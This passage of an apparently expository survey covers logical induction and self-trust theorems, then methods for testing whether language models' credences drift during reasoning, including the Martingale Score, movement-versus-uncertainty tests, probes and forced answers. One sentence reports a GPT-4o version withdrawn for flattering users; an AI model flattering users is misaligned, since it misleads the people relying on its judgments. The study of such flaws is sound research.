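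A more patient trader buys φ₁ on day 1 and sells it on day 2, buys φ₂ on day 2 and sells it on day 4, buys φ₄ on day 4 and sells it on day 8, and so on. It holds one share at a time and makes 10 cents on each, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't have this pattern of prices. The profit accumulates slowly, though, reaching $1 by day 1,024 and $2 by day 1,048,576.

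The same strategy works if prices rise only on average. If half of the sentences' prices go to 0.90 and half go to 0.30, the trader gains 40 cents or loses 20 cents on each. As long as the average profit on the sentences it trades settles at 10 cents, its total profit grows without limit, and its early losses are finite. If only some of the prices rise, the trader needs an efficient rule for picking out those sentences.

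The preemptive learning theorem covers price rises whose timing nobody knows in advance. Suppose that for every large n the price of φₙ reaches at least 0.60 on day n or some later day. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price on day n itself, must eventually stay above any given number less than 0.60, such as 0.599. Otherwise, a trader could buy each underpriced sentence and wait for the rise. The same holds in reverse for falls.

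This is how a logical inductor learns to anticipate proofs. If every φₙ is a theorem, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, which were often unproved. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could believe the next one before he had a proof. If his credence had started at 0.5 for each claim and risen to 1 after each proof, anyone who knew Ramanujan's record could have predicted the rise.

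When no efficient method can predict the answers, the inductor learns their overall frequency. For example, the nth claim might be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit in time. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1. Each credence goes to 0 or 1 once the computation finishes. About one in ten rises by 0.9 and the rest fall by 0.1, so the average change is about zero.

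### Trust in one's own later credences

These results concern how the inductor's prices behave, whereas the self-trust theorems concern what it expects its later prices to be. The prices come from a program, and arithmetic can describe programs, so some sentences are about the inductor's later prices. The inductor gives credences to these sentences as well.

Let X be a number between 0 and 1 whose value is fixed by a definition but which the inductor may not yet have computed. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of X on day n, written Eₙ[X], as the price of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If X turns out to be 0.6, then the first six of the ten sentences in the day 10 bundle are true and their shares pay 10 cents each, so the bundle pays 60 cents.

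The theorems specify the later day with a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n) and is computable in time polynomial in f(n). This time limit lets a trader work out, by the time day f(n) arrives, that it is the appointed day. Both f(n) = 2n and f(n) = 2ⁿ qualify. Below, m stands for f(n), and ≈ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows.

The theorem called "no expected net update" says that, for any deferral function and any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ,

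Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)].

On day n, the inductor's credence in φₙ is approximately the credence it expects to have on day m. To see why, suppose the price of φₙ is repeatedly 0.50 while the inductor's expected later price is 0.60. A trader buys a share of φₙ for 50 cents and sells, for 60 cents, the bundle that pays the later price. On day m, it sells the share at that day's price, which is what it owes on the bundle, and keeps 10 cents whichever way the price moved. It repeats the trade with another sentence only after the deductive process has confirmed the price on day m, so its possible losses stay bounded.

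Unlike Christiano and colleagues' estimators, a logical inductor can't satisfy this condition just by stipulating it. Its expected later price is the current price of a bundle, so traders could profit by trading the bundle if later prices reliably differed from that price.

The equation constrains only the average, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still have later credences that are too extreme. One example is the reasoner in section 2 that expected to end at 0.9 half the time, but gave claims that ended there only a 70% chance of being true. The conditional form of the theorem rules this out. Let Xₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and let w be a sequence of weights between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can express as continuous functions of the prices so far. Then

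Eₙ[Xₙ · wₘ] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ] · wₘ].

To apply this to a claim, let Xₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false. Its expected value is then approximately the credence in φₙ. Let the weight be 1 when the later credence is close to 0.9 and fall smoothly to 0 elsewhere. For the reasoner above, the left side is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A logical inductor can't sustain such a gap over a sequence of sentences.

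The third theorem, self-trust, replaces "close to 0.9" with "above a threshold", much as Dorst's Trust principle replaces exact values with thresholds. Let pₙ be a threshold that an efficient program can compute continuously from the prices so far, and let δₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions. Define a ramp rₙ that is 0 if the later credence Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ, and rises in a straight line between them. Writing 1(φₙ) for the number that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem is

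Eₙ[1(φₙ) · rₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[rₙ],

where ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side tends to zero. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later credence in φₙ will be above 0.95, then under that supposition it already gives φₙ a credence of at least 0.95, even if it currently considers φₙ unlikely.

The theorem needs the ramp because some sentences refer to the inductor's own credences. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day m will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so an inductor that supposes this should give φₙ a credence near 0. A version of the theorem with a sharp threshold would therefore fail. The inductor's price for such a sentence settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the ramp gives almost no weight to a price barely above the threshold. Logical inductors therefore generally trust their later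 credences but can disagree with them about paradoxical sentences.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are all about limits, and none gives a rate of convergence. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the credences stay within it, but the theorems don't specify that day. For the convergence of credences in theorems, no computable rate can exist. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ, how many days the credence in φ would take to settle within any given distance of 1 if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the credence was lower than the program allowed. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its credence converges to something less than 1, so the second search succeeds. But logicians have proved that no program can decide provability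 in arithmetic.

A logical inductor's credences can be arbitrarily wrong on any finite number of days. Setting them all to zero on day 23, for example, would leave it a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days can't turn a trader's bounded profit into an unbounded one. So no finite record of credences, however erratic, can prove that a reasoner violates the logical induction criterion.

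The criterion also rules out only the drift that an efficient trader can find. If only an exponential-time computation can identify the sentences whose credences are about to rise, no efficient trader can profit from them, and the inductor's credences on those sentences may drift forever. "Efficient" here means computable in polynomial time, which is a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on traders, such as time proportional to n², would give faster but less capable inductors. Users of the theory therefore have to decide how much computation a reasoner should have used to predict its own credences.

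Even an ideal inductor can look badly biased for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In each cluster, the sentences are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even and all false otherwise. The right credence in each sentence is 0.5. But if the fourth cluster turns out to be true, then at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the credences in a thousand of them rise together from 0.5 to 1. Nobody could have predicted this rise, because it depends on a single digit. For sequences like this, the theorems guarantee only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often. The average error does converge to zero on any efficiently chosen subsequence whose sentences are far enough apart that a program can check each one before the inductor has to assign a credence to the next.

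Finally, the algorithm is far too slow to run. Each day, it must simulate a growing collection of traders and find prices by trying lists of credences one after another until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't meant for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal method for predicting observations. A logical inductor also doesn't choose what to work on, since its deductive process lists theorems in a fixed order, whether or not they bear on a question someone wants answered.

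### A related standard for choices

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard called bounded inductive rationality, which applies to choices instead of credences. It concerns an agent that faces a series of decision problems, some of which may involve computations it can't finish, such as bets on remote digits of π. The agent considers hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and predict its reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

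Suppose the agent is repeatedly offered a choice between 5 cents for certain and a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of 10 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, tests will confirm this, so the agent must learn to choose the ticket. Another hypothesis that recommends the ticket but predicts 50 cents will fail its tests, and the agent can ignore it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that agents of this kind learn to value both random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward.

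The same reasoning applies to drift if the agent chooses which credence to report and is rewarded for accuracy. Suppose further thought predictably raises its credences in a certain kind of claim and makes them more accurate. A hypothesis that recommends reporting the higher credence at once will then earn a better reward. Since the agent must keep testing this hypothesis, it will find that the correction helps and adopt it. If further thought instead made its credences less accurate, a hypothesis that recommended moving toward them early would fail its tests. The reward can also include a penalty for longer thinking, so a hypothesis can recommend stopping sooner, which logical induction cannot express.

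The theory also covers games, in which the other players may be predicting the agent. Bounded inductive rationality does not assume logical omniscience, which leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. The theory includes a "folk theorem" for the strategies that such agents can converge to. In game theory, a folk theorem describes the range of strategies that repeated play can support. Like the logical induction criterion, however, bounded inductive rationality concerns an endless sequence of problems, so an agent that must test a hypothesis infinitely often may still take arbitrarily long to test it for the first time.

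## How drift is tested, and movements that only look like drift

Logical induction judges a reasoner over an endless sequence of claims, but an experimenter may have only a few hundred traces. Experiments on real models therefore test the simpler rule that credences in fixed claims form a martingale, and they do so by averaging over many traces. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, who wanted to judge whether people revise forecasts rationally without knowing what the right forecast was, give a condition that these tests share. Write pₜ for a reasoner's credence in a fixed claim at step t, and let w be any number that depends only on what the reasoner had produced by then. If the credences form a martingale,

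E[w × (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)] = 0.

If w is always 1, the condition is that the average change is zero. Other choices of w test for other patterns, and each can miss drift that another would detect.

Even the average change can hide drift. Suppose a model always grows surer of whichever answer it favoured first. If that answer is "true" for half of the claims and "false" for the other half, the rises and falls in its credence in "true" can cancel. The experimenter can avoid this by tracking the credence in the answer the model favoured at the start. That answer is fixed from then on, so the rule applies to it in full.

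### Splitting a change into drift and surprise

A theorem of Doob's splits each change into two parts:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = bₜ + ηₜ, where bₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ − pₜ | Fₜ].

Here Fₜ is everything the model has produced so far, bₜ is the drift, and ηₜ is a surprise that averages zero given Fₜ. A change in credence can be split into these two parts in only one way. In the prime number example, a coherent reasoner with a credence of 0.6 moves to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, so its drift is 0 and its surprise is +0.3 or −0.3. A reasoner that moves to 0.9 three times in four, and to 0.3 otherwise, has a drift of 0.15 and a surprise of +0.15 after a rise or −0.45 after a fall.

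Drift in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps, while surprises partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If drift is 0.005 per step and a typical surprise is 0.03, then after 40 steps the total drift is 0.2 and the total surprise is typically about 0.19. Nobody could tell the two apart in a single trace. Averaging over 100 independent traces leaves the drift at 0.2 but reduces the typical surprise to about 0.02.

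Because nobody can observe bₜ directly, Zhou and colleagues estimate drift in current-answer accuracy by training a small network, the critic, to forecast the next change from the model's internal activations. A forecast g scores 2gΔ − g², where Δ is the change that follows. The best possible forecast is bₜ itself, which scores bₜ² on average. For the reasoner with a drift of 0.15, a forecast of 0.15 scores 0.0225 on average, but for a coherent reasoner any nonzero forecast g scores −g² on average.

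A critic that reliably scores above zero on fresh traces has found drift. It plays much the same role as a trader in logical induction, and its size limits how much computation can go into finding drift. A small critic can detect only the drift it can represent, so a score of zero doesn't rule out drift.

### Regressing the change on the earlier credence

He and colleagues use a simpler forecast based on the credence alone. They fit a straight line to many claims,

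Δᵢ = β₀ + β₁pᵢ + εᵢ,

where pᵢ is the credence in claim i before some reasoning, Δᵢ is the change during it, and εᵢ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope, which they call the Martingale Score, is

β₁ = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where a bar marks an average over the claims. If the credences form a martingale, the expected slope is zero. With a slope of 0.1 and an intercept β₀ of −0.05, a credence of 0.9 rises by 0.04 on average and a credence of 0.1 falls by 0.04, so the reasoner becomes surer of what it already thought. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, and they report positive slopes in most of the settings they tried.

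A shift that affects all claims equally doesn't change the slope. If every credence rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero, and only the intercept would show the drift.

He and colleagues considered regressing only the direction of the change, but rejected this because it ignores the size and gave erratic results. This test would also wrongly flag coherent reasoners, because the direction of a rational change can be predictable even when the average change is zero.

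### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's own test compares how much a credence moves with how much it settles. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)², and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a martingale,

E[movement] = E[fall in uncertainty].

This follows from an identity for a single step:

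(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

The right side is a change in credence multiplied by a number known before the change, so its average is zero for a martingale.

In the prime number example, the credence changes by 0.3 either way, so the movement is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.09 after a pass or 0.21 after a fail. These average 0.15, so uncertainty also falls by 0.09 on average. The reasoner that ends at 0.9 three times in four has the same movement, but its uncertainty falls by 0.12 on average, so it becomes surer than its movement justifies.

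The factor 2pₜ − 1 is zero at a credence of 0.5, so the test can't detect drift that starts there. For example, a model that always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass. For a single step, if the earlier credences average 0.5 across claims, this test and the regression test measure the same thing, because movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals −2 times the regression slope times the variance of those credences.

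Augenblick and Rabin simulated biased reasoners that received 20 signals, each right three times in four. A reasoner that partly forgot its earlier evidence, by raising its prior odds to the power 0.75 at each update, moved 2.44 times as much as its fall in uncertainty justified. One that exaggerated its existing view, by raising its prior odds to the power 1.25, moved 0.90 times as much as justified. The test is much less sensitive to this kind of confirmation bias than to forgetting, although confirmation bias is closer to what He and colleagues suspect in language models.

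To judge whether an average difference could be due to chance, Augenblick and Rabin divide it by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. They advise doing this only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. Suppose a reasoner checks a 100-line proof, starting with a credence of 0.5 that every line is right and thinking each line equally likely to fail. Each line that passes raises its credence slightly, the first from 0.5 to about 0.503, and a line that fails drops it to zero. In half of such traces, the credence rises at all 100 lines, but the total movement in each of these traces is less than 0.003. A small sample of them could look like overwhelming evidence of drift, even though the reasoner is coherent. Steps like the hurried primality test each contribute 0.09, so 34 of them would meet the threshold.

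A single trace can sometimes be enough to show that a model is probably not a coherent reasoner. For a coherent reasoner that starts at 0.5 and ends certain, total movement provably exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. A credence that swings between 0.2 and 0.8 adds 0.36 with each one-way swing and passes this limit after eight swings. If the model doesn't end certain, the experimenter can add the true answer as a last reading.

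### What a coherent reasoner does anyway

Several quantities that experimenters might plot rise on average even when a reasoner makes no mistake. This table shows them for the coherent reasoner in the prime number example.

| Quantity | Before the test | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the number is prime | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Credence that it is prime, when it is in fact prime | 0.60 | 0.75 |
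| Credence in the correct answer, whichever it is | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in the favoured answer | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Credence in the answer finally chosen | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A coherent reasoner can't expect further thought to lower its confidence in whichever answer it favours, because it can keep its present answer whatever it finds. Its expected confidence rises only if some finding would change its answer. If the test could move the credence in "prime" only to 0.65 or 0.55, "prime" would stay the favoured answer and average confidence would stay at 0.6. In the example, a fail changes the favoured answer to "composite", so average confidence and accuracy both rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Growing confidence therefore counts against a model only when its accuracy doesn't rise to match.

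A calibrated reasoner's credence in true claims rises on average. Experimenters often have an answer key, and if they follow only the claims known to be true, they can mistake this rise for drift. A prime number passes the test three times in four, so the average credence for primes after the test is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The rise of 0.15 equals the drift of the incoherent reasoner that ends at 0.9 three times in four, so anyone who looked only at true claims couldn't tell the two apart. In general, a calibrated reasoner's credence in a true claim rises on average by the expected squared movement divided by the initial credence, here 0.09 / 0.6. The average credence for composite numbers falls to 0.375, and since they make up 40% of cases, the overall average is still 0.6. The credence in the correct answer to a question tends to rise for the same reason.

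Tracking credence in the model's final answer is worse. After a pass, the final answer is "prime", and credence in it has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. After a fail, the final answer is "composite", and credence in it has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. Every trace shows a rise of 0.3, because the model chose its answer after credence in that answer had risen. The experimenter has used the end of the trace to decide which credence to track from the beginning, which the martingale condition doesn't allow.

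A change of scale can also create apparent drift. Language models compute scores on a logarithmic scale, so researchers may track the log-odds of a claim, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of its probability. In the example, the log-odds start at 0.41 and move to 2.20 or −0.85, for an average of 0.67. The log-odds therefore drift upward on average even though the probability is a martingale, so tests of the rule have to use probabilities.

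### Current answers and final answers

An exact forecast of the final answer is a martingale whether thinking improves answers or makes them worse, so a steady forecast is not evidence that thinking is harmless. But the accuracy of the current answer can drift even when the reasoner does nothing wrong.

Write aₜ for current-answer accuracy and vₜ for the final-answer forecast. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between them equals minus the expected drift still to come:

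aₜ − vₜ = −E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + … | Fₜ],

where each b is now the expected change in current-answer accuracy at one step. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so aₜ and vₜ must be equal. Since the forecast has no expected change, drift in current-answer accuracy has to close the whole gap. Before the hurried primality test, accuracy is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.8, so the expected drift is +0.2. For a trace whose current answer has a 75% chance of being right but whose final answer has only a 50% chance, the drift still to come is −0.25. Stopping there would raise expected accuracy by 0.25.

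A coherent reasoner that always gives its best guess can't become less accurate on average as it thinks, but it will sometimes abandon a correct answer. In the example, the answer before the test is always "prime", and when the number is prime, the test wrongly fails it a quarter of the time. An experimenter who looked only at cases where the answer before the test was correct would see accuracy fall from 100% to 75%. Over all numbers, the reasoner loses a correct answer in 15% of cases and corrects a wrong one in 35%, for a net gain of 20 percentage points. Abandoned correct answers are evidence of a fault only if they outnumber the corrections or happen more often than the reasoner's uncertainty would justify. Experimenters should also compare the same traces at each length, since traces on easier questions tend to finish early and drop out.

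Zhou and colleagues estimate the gap in a real model by forcing an answer at some point in a trace and separately letting the model continue several times from the same point. They also tried to widen the gap by inserting a sentence that claimed there had been an error and gave a wrong answer. They did this at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a competition mathematics problem. Answers forced right afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, but continued traces ended correctly 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the inserted sentence. Forced answers alone would suggest that the model had lost the solution, while a forecast of its final answer would barely change.

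### Two biases in the regression

The regression assumes that the experimenter knows the earlier credence exactly. Suppose instead that each reading is the true credence plus independent random noise with variance σ². A reading that is too high by chance makes the earlier credence look high and the following change look low, which pushes the slope below zero. If the true credences form a martingale and their variance across claims is V, the expected slope in a large sample is

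−σ² / (V + σ²).

For example, if the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would seem to retreat from its earlier views. The same noise would hide real entrenchment, since a true slope of 0.25 would come out as zero. The experimenter can remove this bias by taking two independent readings of the earlier credence, then using one as the predictor and the other to calculate the change. Noise in the predictor would still shrink a true slope of 0.25 to 0.2, but it could not change the slope's sign.

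Noise also affects the movement test by adding 2σ² to the expected excess movement at each step. With σ = 0.1, the coherent reasoner in the prime number example would show a movement of 0.11 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.09, a ratio of 1.22. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of about 1.2 for human forecasters of geopolitical events, but they calculate that noise would have to be implausibly large to explain their ratio.

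The other bias makes a reasoner look entrenched even when its later thinking is flawless. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.8 to many claims, of which 90% are true, and 0.2 to as many others, of which 10% are true. After thinking, it has a credence of 1 in every true claim and 0 in every false one. The average credence rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the second. If we plot the average change in credence against the initial credence, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

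This drift is real, because the reasoner could have learned from its record that its early credences were too cautious. But "entrenchment" is a misleading term for it, because the reasoner didn't ignore evidence or favour its first view. Overconfident early credences instead make the slope negative. If only 70% of the claims at 0.8 and 30% of those at 0.2 were true, perfect later thinking would give a slope of minus one third. The slope alone doesn't show whether the early or the later credences are miscalibrated, and on value questions nobody can check how often the claims at each early credence turn out true, because there is no answer key.

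### Ways of reading a credence

Both biases depend on how the experimenter measures the model's credence. The most direct way is to ask the model for a number. People and models tend to give round numbers, but rounding alone seems to do little harm. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% changed the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty by only 0.1%, while rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by about 9%. Systematic errors matter more. A model that rarely states a number near 0 or 1 will look underconfident early on, and if it states more extreme numbers after long reasoning, the slope will be positive. Asking for a number partway through a trace can also change the reasoning that follows, unless the experimenter asks in a separate copy.

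An experimenter can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (the units of text it produces) for each possible answer, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. The same text always gives the same probabilities, so there is no sampling noise. This method works best when the possible answers are known in advance. Its errors are systematic. If the probabilities early in the trace are too close to 0 or 1, the slope will be negative, and if they are too close to 0.5, it will be positive.

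Forced answering works for open-ended questions, but a single answer is either right or wrong, so it is a very noisy reading of a probability. If the model would give a particular answer 60% of the time, the share of ten forced answers that match it has a variance of 0.024, more than twice the noise variance in the regression example. The model also does a little more computation while it produces the answer, as *Reasoning Theater* notes, so the reading reflects slightly more thought than the trace contains.

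The phrase that asks for a final answer also affects the results. When Zhou and colleagues closed the reasoning block in 160 truncated traces without adding that phrase, 69% of the continuations gave no answer, because the model tended to go on reasoning. When it did answer, its answer and the forced answer were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. The forced answer is therefore partly a product of the procedure, at least at points where the model would not have stopped by itself. The spacing of the readings matters too. When they forced an answer every 512 tokens in 240 traces, they found five that had held a correct answer early but ended wrong. Forcing one every 256 tokens raised the count to seven.

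He et al. use a judge, a second language model that reads the reasoning and scores the belief it expresses from 0 to 1. They chose this method because they considered stated numbers and token probabilities unreliable, and because users see the text. GPT-4o, their judge, gave scores that correlated at 0.88 with one human evaluator's and 0.72 with another's. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of DeepSeek-V3, the alternative judge they compared on the most data.

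A high correlation between judges doesn't rule out either bias. If two judges have independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.78 means that 22% of the variance in their scores is noise. If the errors were also independent from one step to the next, they would lower the slope by about 0.22, which is larger than almost every slope He and colleagues report. Since most of those slopes are positive, either the judge's errors mostly carry over from step to step or the true entrenchment is stronger than the scores suggest. Judges could also share a systematic error. If they give middling scores to early text that doesn't yet commit to anything, the model will look underconfident at first and the slope will be too high. The judge in *Reasoning Theater* had to predict the model's final answer but could reply "N/A" when the text gave too little to go on, which also discouraged it from working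 out the answer itself.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a probability from the model's internal activations. It can give a reading at every step without interrupting the trace, but its errors can look like drift. If each reading is wrong by at most 0.05, the estimated drift at a step can be wrong by up to 0.1, which is large compared with the drift most experiments look for.

Zhou and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model's final answer would be correct and another to predict whether its current answer was correct, then measured how much of each probe's movement a critic could predict. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the final-answer probe scored 0.42 and the current-answer probe scored 0.33. The estimation method inflates both scores somewhat, but an exact forecast of the final answer has no drift, so a perfect final-answer probe should have scored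 near zero. The critic was at least partly predicting that probe's errors, so the 0.33 can't count as evidence of drift in the model's answers.

A probe could show this kind of drift even if it were perfectly calibrated at every step. Suppose a fair coin has landed, and a signal that is right four times in five indicates heads. A probe that picks up the signal gives heads a probability of 0.8. At the next step, the model still retains the signal, but the activations that the probe reads no longer show it, so the probe gives 0.5. Both readings are calibrated and the fall is completely predictable, yet the model's own credence never moved. Zhou and colleagues added a running average of earlier activations to the probe's input. The score for the final-answer probe fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and they could not tell whether the remaining score came from lost information or from errors in the fitting.

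## Regression and resampling tests of belief updates

The regression test that He et al. presented at NeurIPS 2025 is the broadest published check of whether a model's credences drift while it reasons. Other researchers have compared models' probabilities before and after showing them evidence, or have asked a model the same question many times in a row to see whether its probabilities settle.

### The Martingale Score in three domains

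He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model. The others reasoned because the prompt told them to think step by step. The questions came from three sources:

- the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, with events that resolved after the models' training data ended
- r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it
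- submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, where the model read the abstract and reviews and decided whether to accept the paper

Each question concerned a fixed claim, such as "this paper will be accepted", so the rule against predictable changes in credence applies fully. The models either wrote a chain of thought or debated a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, a prompt that urged them to consider that they might be wrong, or a prompt that told them to argue only for their existing belief.

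With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had positive slopes, which indicate entrenchment, and 48 of these were statistically significant.

| Domain | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Mean slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes, debate | Mean slope, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
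| ICLR reviews | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

The chain-of-thought means are as published, and the debate means are calculated from the individual slopes. The published mean for ICLR reviews matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. Three of those slopes are negative, and keeping their signs gives a mean of 0.057.

These slopes are small, but each describes a single reasoning step. If the same slope applied at every step and the neutral point were 0.5, ten steps with a slope of 0.103 would multiply a credence's distance from 0.5 by about 2.7, raising a credence of 0.60 to 0.77. The forecasting slope of 0.037 would raise the same credence to 0.64.

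He et al. conclude from a pooled regression that debate reduces entrenchment. The individual slopes support this for forecasting and r/ChangeMyView but not for ICLR reviews, where debate had the larger slopes. The prompts made little difference on average. The mean slope was 0.082 for models told to argue only for their existing belief, 0.075 with no system prompt, and 0.072 for models told to doubt themselves, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

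They also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for flattering users. With slightly different prompts, its slopes were close to the later version's, for example 0.070 against 0.067 on r/ChangeMyView with no system prompt. The score therefore seems to measure something other than a tendency to agree with users.

### Whose credence the judge reports

All of these credences come from GPT-4o as a judge. Before the first step and after each later one, GPT-4o is told to give its own probability that the claim is true, as an independent observer, rather than to estimate what the reasoning model believes. A positive slope therefore means that GPT-4o's credence tends to move further in the direction it already leaned as it reads another model's reasoning. This may resemble the effect on a human reader, but it is indirect evidence about the reasoning model's own credences.

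This could explain why the three negative slopes all came from ICLR reviews where the model had to argue only for its existing belief, even though entrenchment should be strongest there. If a model favours accepting most papers and argues for this one-sidedly, it could raise the judge's credence to 0.9 both for papers that started at 0.3 and for those that started at 0.7. The judge's low credences would then rise more than its high ones, and the slope would be negative even though the model never changed its initial opinion.

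The judge also receives all the steps at once and scores them all in a single reply. It is told to base each score only on the text so far, but later steps can still influence earlier scores. Suppose the true credences form a martingale, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions before a step and a typical change of 0.1 during it. If each early score is a fifth of the way from the true early credence to the later one, the regression gives a slope of about 0.04, roughly the forecasting average. An experimenter could avoid this by getting each score in a separate conversation that shows the judge only the text up to that step.

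### Entrenchment or early underconfidence

Even if the judge's scores were accurate, a positive slope could mean either that the later credences were too extreme, as He and colleagues think, or that the early ones were too cautious.

He et al. support their reading with Brier scores, which measure the average squared distance between a probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. Across their forecasting setups, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, their fitted line is slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. The relationship remained when they controlled for the model, prompt, domain and reasoning method.

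A final Brier score above 0.25 is evidence against early underconfidence. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and because the penalty is a squared distance, a model that scores worse than that would improve by moving all its final credences part of the way toward 0.5. The final credences in the setups that scored above 0.25 were therefore too extreme, and less extreme early credences would probably have done better. This is the study's best evidence for harmful drift, but it covers only the forecasting setups with the largest slopes.

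The evidence is weaker elsewhere. He and colleagues found no such relationship for ICLR reviews, which they attribute to the randomness of acceptance decisions, and r/ChangeMyView has no answer key to test against. Their comparison uses the slope's absolute value, so it counts models that retreat from their early views as no better than models that move further toward them. It also compares different setups, so a prompt that makes a model reason badly could raise the slope and worsen the forecasts without either causing the other.

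Another of their findings seems to support the underconfidence reading, but it relies on a measure that rewards overconfidence. Across their experiments, credences moved slightly closer to the truth on average, as measured by the plain distance between credence and outcome. Suppose 60% of the claims to which a model gives 0.6 are true, and it then raises its credence in all of them to 0.8. The average distance from the truth falls from 0.48 to 0.44, but the Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy, worsens from 0.24 to 0.28.

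The forecasting data could settle the question, since the outcomes show whether the early credences were calibrated. Comparing the Brier scores of the first and last credences in the same traces would show whether the reasoning improved the forecasts overall.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applied the same score to a task with outside evidence. The models searched for the best biochemical candidate and revised their probabilities for that candidate's features after each experimental result. After correcting the slope for noise in the readings, the study reports that the models overreacted to new results and did not entrench. The pattern in He and colleagues' data may therefore not extend to models that receive real evidence.

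The study also tests whether one change in credence predicts the next, and noise causes a different problem here. A reading that is too high by chance makes the change before it look too large and the change after it too small. Even if a credence never moved, independent noise in its readings would give a slope of −0.5 between consecutive changes, which would look like severe overreaction.

### Probabilities before and after prompted evidence

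Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, looked for a general formula that relates a model's probabilities before and after it sees evidence. They asked models for a probability for each candidate answer to 4,975 questions, mostly in science and general knowledge. They then showed the model evidence about the candidates, such as scores from a program that checks answers, critiques or retrieved text, and asked for new probabilities. The formula that fitted best was

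log q̃(i) = α (log q(i) + log b(i)) + c,

where q(i) is the first probability for answer i, q̃(i) is the revised one, b(i) is the strength of the evidence for that answer, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 1, this is Bayes' theorem, with b as the probability of the evidence given each answer. A larger α exaggerates both the evidence and the model's first view, while a smaller α weakens both.

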